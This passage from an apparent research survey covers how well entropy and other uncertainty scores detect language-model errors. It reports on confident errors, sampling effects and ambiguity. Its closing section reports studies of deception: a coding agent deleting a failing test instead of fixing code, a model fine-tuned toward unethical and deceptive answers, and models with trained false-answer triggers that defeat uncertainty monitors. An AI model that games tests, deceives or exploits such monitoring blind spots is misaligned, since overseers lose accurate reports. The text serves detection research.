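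Low-entropy errors are common enough to matter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds that the entropy of a model's answers falls as it reasons and ends low whether the final answer is right or wrong. Checking whether answers agree can miss the same errors. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 0.38 to 0.51 for the eight-billion-parameter model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes. Later checks do not help if the first check accepts low-entropy answers, as in Liu's cascade.

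To estimate how many errors an entropy ranking misses, an operator can use part of the verification budget to check a random sample of the outputs that the ranking would skip. Suppose the operator checks the 160 outputs with the highest entropy and finds 50 errors, then checks 40 of the other 840 at random and finds two. The estimated error rate among the 840 is 5 per cent, or 42 errors, which brings the estimated total to 92, compared with a true total of 100. By this estimate, the 160 highest-entropy outputs contain a little over half of all errors.

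If the 40 random checks had instead been used on the next outputs in the ranking, they would have found ten errors rather than about two. A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate. With two errors in 40 checks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.6 to 17 per cent. Even if all 40 outputs were right, an error rate of 7 per cent would still be plausible. Pooling ten such batches with the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 3 to 8 per cent, provided that neither the model nor the questions changed between batches.

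Random checks also help explain changes in the hit rate. Suppose the share of errors among the highest-ranked outputs drops from 31 to 20 per cent after a model update. If the error rate in the random sample falls too, the model has probably improved. If it rises, more errors now have low entropy, and the operator should move checks away from the top of the ranking.

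## When low or high entropy misleads

Entropy helps find errors only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. This doesn't always hold, because a model can repeat nearly the same wrong answer or give right answers that vary a lot. Faulty measurement can also hide real variation or exaggerate it. Even when measured correctly, entropy reflects only how settled a choice is, so a model can do harm with very low entropy.

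### False answers that never change

A model can learn a falsehood from its training text and repeat it in every sample, which gives low entropy on a wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 nats for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58. Probes on the models' activations reached 0.77 to 0.92.

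The problem also affects ordinary factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the answer the model gives without random sampling. They then tested detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors. The AUROCs below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions:

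| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly here almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors that stayed the same across samples. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative, since neither score depends on variation between samples.

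This problem may be worse in larger models. On the science questions, varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 0.79. If a larger model makes 10 of each, it makes half as many errors in total, but the overall AUROC falls to 0.68.

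A second model is the most promising remedy for self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, because different models rarely share them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe on the original model with a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3B Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70B one. The method needs graded answers for training and access to both models' activations.

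### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Missing or false knowledge does not explain every confident error. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model answers correctly with one prompt and wrongly, but with high certainty, with another. Their test had three steps:

1. The model answers a question six times, once without random sampling and five times at a temperature of 0.5. All six answers must be right.
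2. The model answers the same question after a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. If the new answer is wrong, the researchers measure its certainty. They use the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, or semantic entropy.

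Each certainty threshold was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of both. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold. The tests used base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

"Certain" is a relative term here. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child's introduction, it meant a probability above only 0.5, and about 20 per cent of errors met that threshold. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence, because about 20 per cent of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. Between 7 and 36 per cent of them appeared with both introductions, compared with 2 to 13 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size.

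Ordinary prompts can also produce these errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025), a follow-up with 56 ordinary prompts, found that 9 to 43 per cent of the errors on questions a model could answer were confident ones. In another part of the study, Llama 3.1 8B gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear under a plain prompt, but as the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

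These percentages are shares of errors, and errors are uncommon on questions that a model can answer. With ordinary prompts, the base version of Mistral 7B got 4.9 per cent of such questions wrong on TriviaQA and 9.2 per cent on Natural Questions. Multiplying these error rates by the shares of errors that were confident implies that the model made confident errors on roughly 0.6 to 4 per cent of the questions it could answer.

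Probes again did better than certainty scores. On average across six models, certainty-based methods handled errors well overall but did much worse on confident errors, while a probe's performance dropped only slightly. Training on more examples of confident errors improved the probe further, but it still missed many of them.

### Rephrasing the question

If an answer depends on the prompt, rephrasing the question may expose an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this idea to sort errors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error is recoverable if any variant produces the right answer, and persistent if no variant does and the model never expresses doubt. They call persistent errors "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word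 for wrong answers that change with the random seed.

The next table shows how the errors divided, and how many of them seven detectors based on uncertainty missed on average:

| Instruction to the model | Recoverable | Persistent | Doubt expressed | Recoverable errors missed | Persistent errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% | 35.9% | 50.4% |

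Persistent errors were no harder to detect before the model could say "I don't know". Once it could, most of them moved to the category of expressed doubt, and the detectors missed half of the few that remained, though that share varied widely between detectors. The shift may be smaller in practice than it looks, because doubt under a single variant is enough to move a question into that category, and the model's answer to the original wording may still sound certain.

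The methods corrected about 30 per cent of the recoverable errors they detected, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of the persistent ones. For persistent errors, signals from the model's activations worked better than stated doubt or disagreement between samples. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort the errors reliably. Sorting requires an answer key, which an operator does not have during normal use. But the operator can still check whether the answer changes between paraphrases, which is a warning sign that repeated sampling from one prompt could miss.

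Low entropy can also come from a refusal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a trained "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident right answer. An operator should therefore identify refusals before using entropy to judge the remaining answers. The same paper reports that the usual relation between entropy and error reverses on requests for citations, so a system has to look the citations up.

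### Open and ambiguous questions

Entropy can be high when nothing is wrong, such as when a question has several right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how much open and ambiguous questions weaken uncertainty scores. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a key detail, so the right response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1.

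Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much answer quality improves as a system discards answers, starting with the most uncertain, up to 75 per cent of the total. Random discarding gives 0 and a perfect ranking of the answers gives 1.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
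| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On questions with several right answers, both kinds of entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones, but they lost between a quarter and a third of their value, while stated confidence lost more than half. Results may be worse on other data, since Goloburda and colleagues cite work by Tomov and colleagues in which uncertainty scores became nearly random on such questions.

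Ambiguous questions can make entropy misleading in either direction. A model may alternate between two valid readings, which raises entropy, or settle on one reading when it should ask what the user means, which lowers it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of levels in a game, which could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. It proposes predicting whether a question is ambiguous and treating ambiguous questions separately when predicting errors. Predicted ambiguity labels often worked as well as the true ones.

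*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each part of a request contributes to the uncertainty. The method distinguished ambiguous from clear questions better than the methods it was compared with. A system could use these estimates to ask the user about the unclear part.

Free choice of wording is easier to handle, because grouping answers by meaning removes most of its effect on entropy. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that token-level scores tend to flag too many answers as errors, and free choice of wording may be one reason.

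### Faults in the measurement

Too few samples make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. Five samples will all agree 59 per cent of the time, and the average estimate will be 0.22 nats. Ten samples will all agree 35 per cent of the time, and the average estimate will be 0.27 nats. Operators who cannot draw more samples should at least fit the threshold with the same number of samples they use in deployment.

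Lowering the temperature can have an even larger effect. If those two answers differ in a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes their probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012, and ten samples will all agree 88 per cent of the time. Fifteen samples, the number Tan and colleagues used, will all agree 83 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 21 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Some of their self-consistent errors might therefore vary at a higher temperature. But temperature does not explain all confident errors, because Simhi and colleagues found similar results for semantic entropy at 0.5 and 1.

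Averaging entropy over all the tokens in a response can hide uncertainty about one of them, especially if the response is long. Suppose a model is unsure of a name, and entropy is 1.1 nats at that token and 0.02 at every other. The average is 0.128 nats in a 10-token answer but 0.025 in a 200-token one. Measuring only the tokens of the final answer avoids this dilution, but software has to find them first. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, could locate the final answer in only 52 to 82 per cent of the responses from GLM-4.7-Flash, depending on the test.

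Errors in grouping or grading can create a false pattern. Liu's results depended heavily on the grouping method. A grader that rejects a right answer because of its wording also makes that answer look like a confident error. To prevent this, Simhi and colleagues used strict filters that removed 10 to 45 per cent of the apparent errors, probably including some real ones. The best safeguard is for a person to read a sample of the groups and grades. In the follow-up, Simhi and colleagues read 40 supposed errors and found only one answer that was essentially right.

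Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. An operator can run the finished answer through an open model and compute the entropy from that model's probabilities, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty. The two models may differ in knowledge or style. Computing semantic entropy from answers sampled from the original service avoids this problem.

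### The critique of semantic entropy in training

Some reinforcement learning methods use semantic entropy to set how much a model learns from each prompt, making smaller updates when the sampled answers disagree. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) object to this on two grounds in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*.

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups of answers, not on how far apart their meanings are. If ten answers split evenly into two groups, the entropy is 0.69 nats whether the groups almost agree or describe different solutions. A proposed measure called cosine dispersion averages the distances between all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If the distance between the two groups is 0.1, the dispersion is 0.05, and if the distance is 0.8, it is 0.4. A related score, barycentric transport, measures how far the groups lie from a common centre.

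They also object that entropy does not depend on the reward. Prompts with scattered answers often produce both right and wrong responses, and GRPO learns from that contrast. Making smaller updates on these prompts can discard the most useful part of the training signal.

To test the scores, the researchers correlated them with how often the model solved each problem and with gradient variance, which measures how much the proposed updates differ between samples:

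| Score | Success rate, MATH | Success rate, Olympiad | Gradient variance, MATH | Gradient variance, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −0.32 | −0.42 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.73 | −0.44 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Cosine dispersion | −0.66 | −0.47 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Barycentric transport | −0.73 | −0.45 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The new scores tracked gradient variance better on MATH, but they tracked success no better than semantic entropy did. Semantic entropy also improved training in one test, so it is too strong to say that it fails there. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a small Qwen model reached 66.2 per cent accuracy with plain GRPO, 71.8 with semantic entropy and 73.8 with barycentric transport.

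The objection about distance partly carries over to error detection, since a detector may need to distinguish a near miss from a completely different answer. But distance in meaning is a poor guide to harm. For example, two answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug may differ only in the dose. The objection about rewards does not carry over, because a prompt that yields both right and wrong answers is valuable for training and an error detector should also flag it.

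### Harm without doubt

A model that consistently pursues a bad aim can have low entropy. If a coding agent deletes a failing test with probability 0.99 and repairs the code with probability 0.01, the entropy of its choice is 0.06 nats. The entropy would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped.

Training a model to make unethical choices can lower its entropy. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. On new ethical dilemmas, the model's average token entropy fell from 1.11 to 0.92 nats. They also showed the model one deceptive and one honest response of its own and asked which it would be more likely to write. It chose the deceptive one in 48 per cent of trials, up from 9 per cent before fine-tuning. The responses also became shorter, and the researchers attribute the fall in entropy to a broad change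 in how the model writes, not to deception.

Instructions to give false answers raised entropy in some models and lowered it in another. On the same dilemmas, average entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.23 nats for GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.04 to 0.08 for GLM-4.7-Flash, but fell by 0.06 to 0.14 for the original Qwen3-32B. No single rule about high or low entropy would therefore identify deception in all three models.

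The researchers also tested detection in scenarios that put the model under pressure without asking it to say anything false. GPT-5-Nano read the reasoning and answer in each response and labelled the response as deceptive or not. Average token probability, which is closely related to entropy, had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen and GLM.

Asking these two models to rate how likely their answers were to be correct worked better, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88. In one scenario, Qwen had to advertise a counterfeit luxury item. It proposed a description implying the item was genuine, then rated its answer as almost certainly incorrect. On one benchmark, however, token probability did better than self-rating for GPT-OSS (0.75 against 0.60), although the model produced only about 30 deceptive responses there.

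Deliberate manipulation can make uncertainty scores useless. Asad and colleagues examined six cases where training had taught a model to answer falsely under certain conditions. In one of them, neither token probability nor the model's self-rating did better than chance.

Activations may offer a stronger signal of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a measure of the activations' complexity was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for role-played lies as for honest answers to the same questions. But the tests used three models with only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in the smallest, the measure did not distinguish deception from uncertainty without a matching honest answer for comparison.

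There is little direct evidence on how entropy relates to harmful intent. These experiments cover deceptive text, not reward hacking or harmful actions by agents. A record of what an agent changed is more direct evidence of harm than a measure of its uncertainty.
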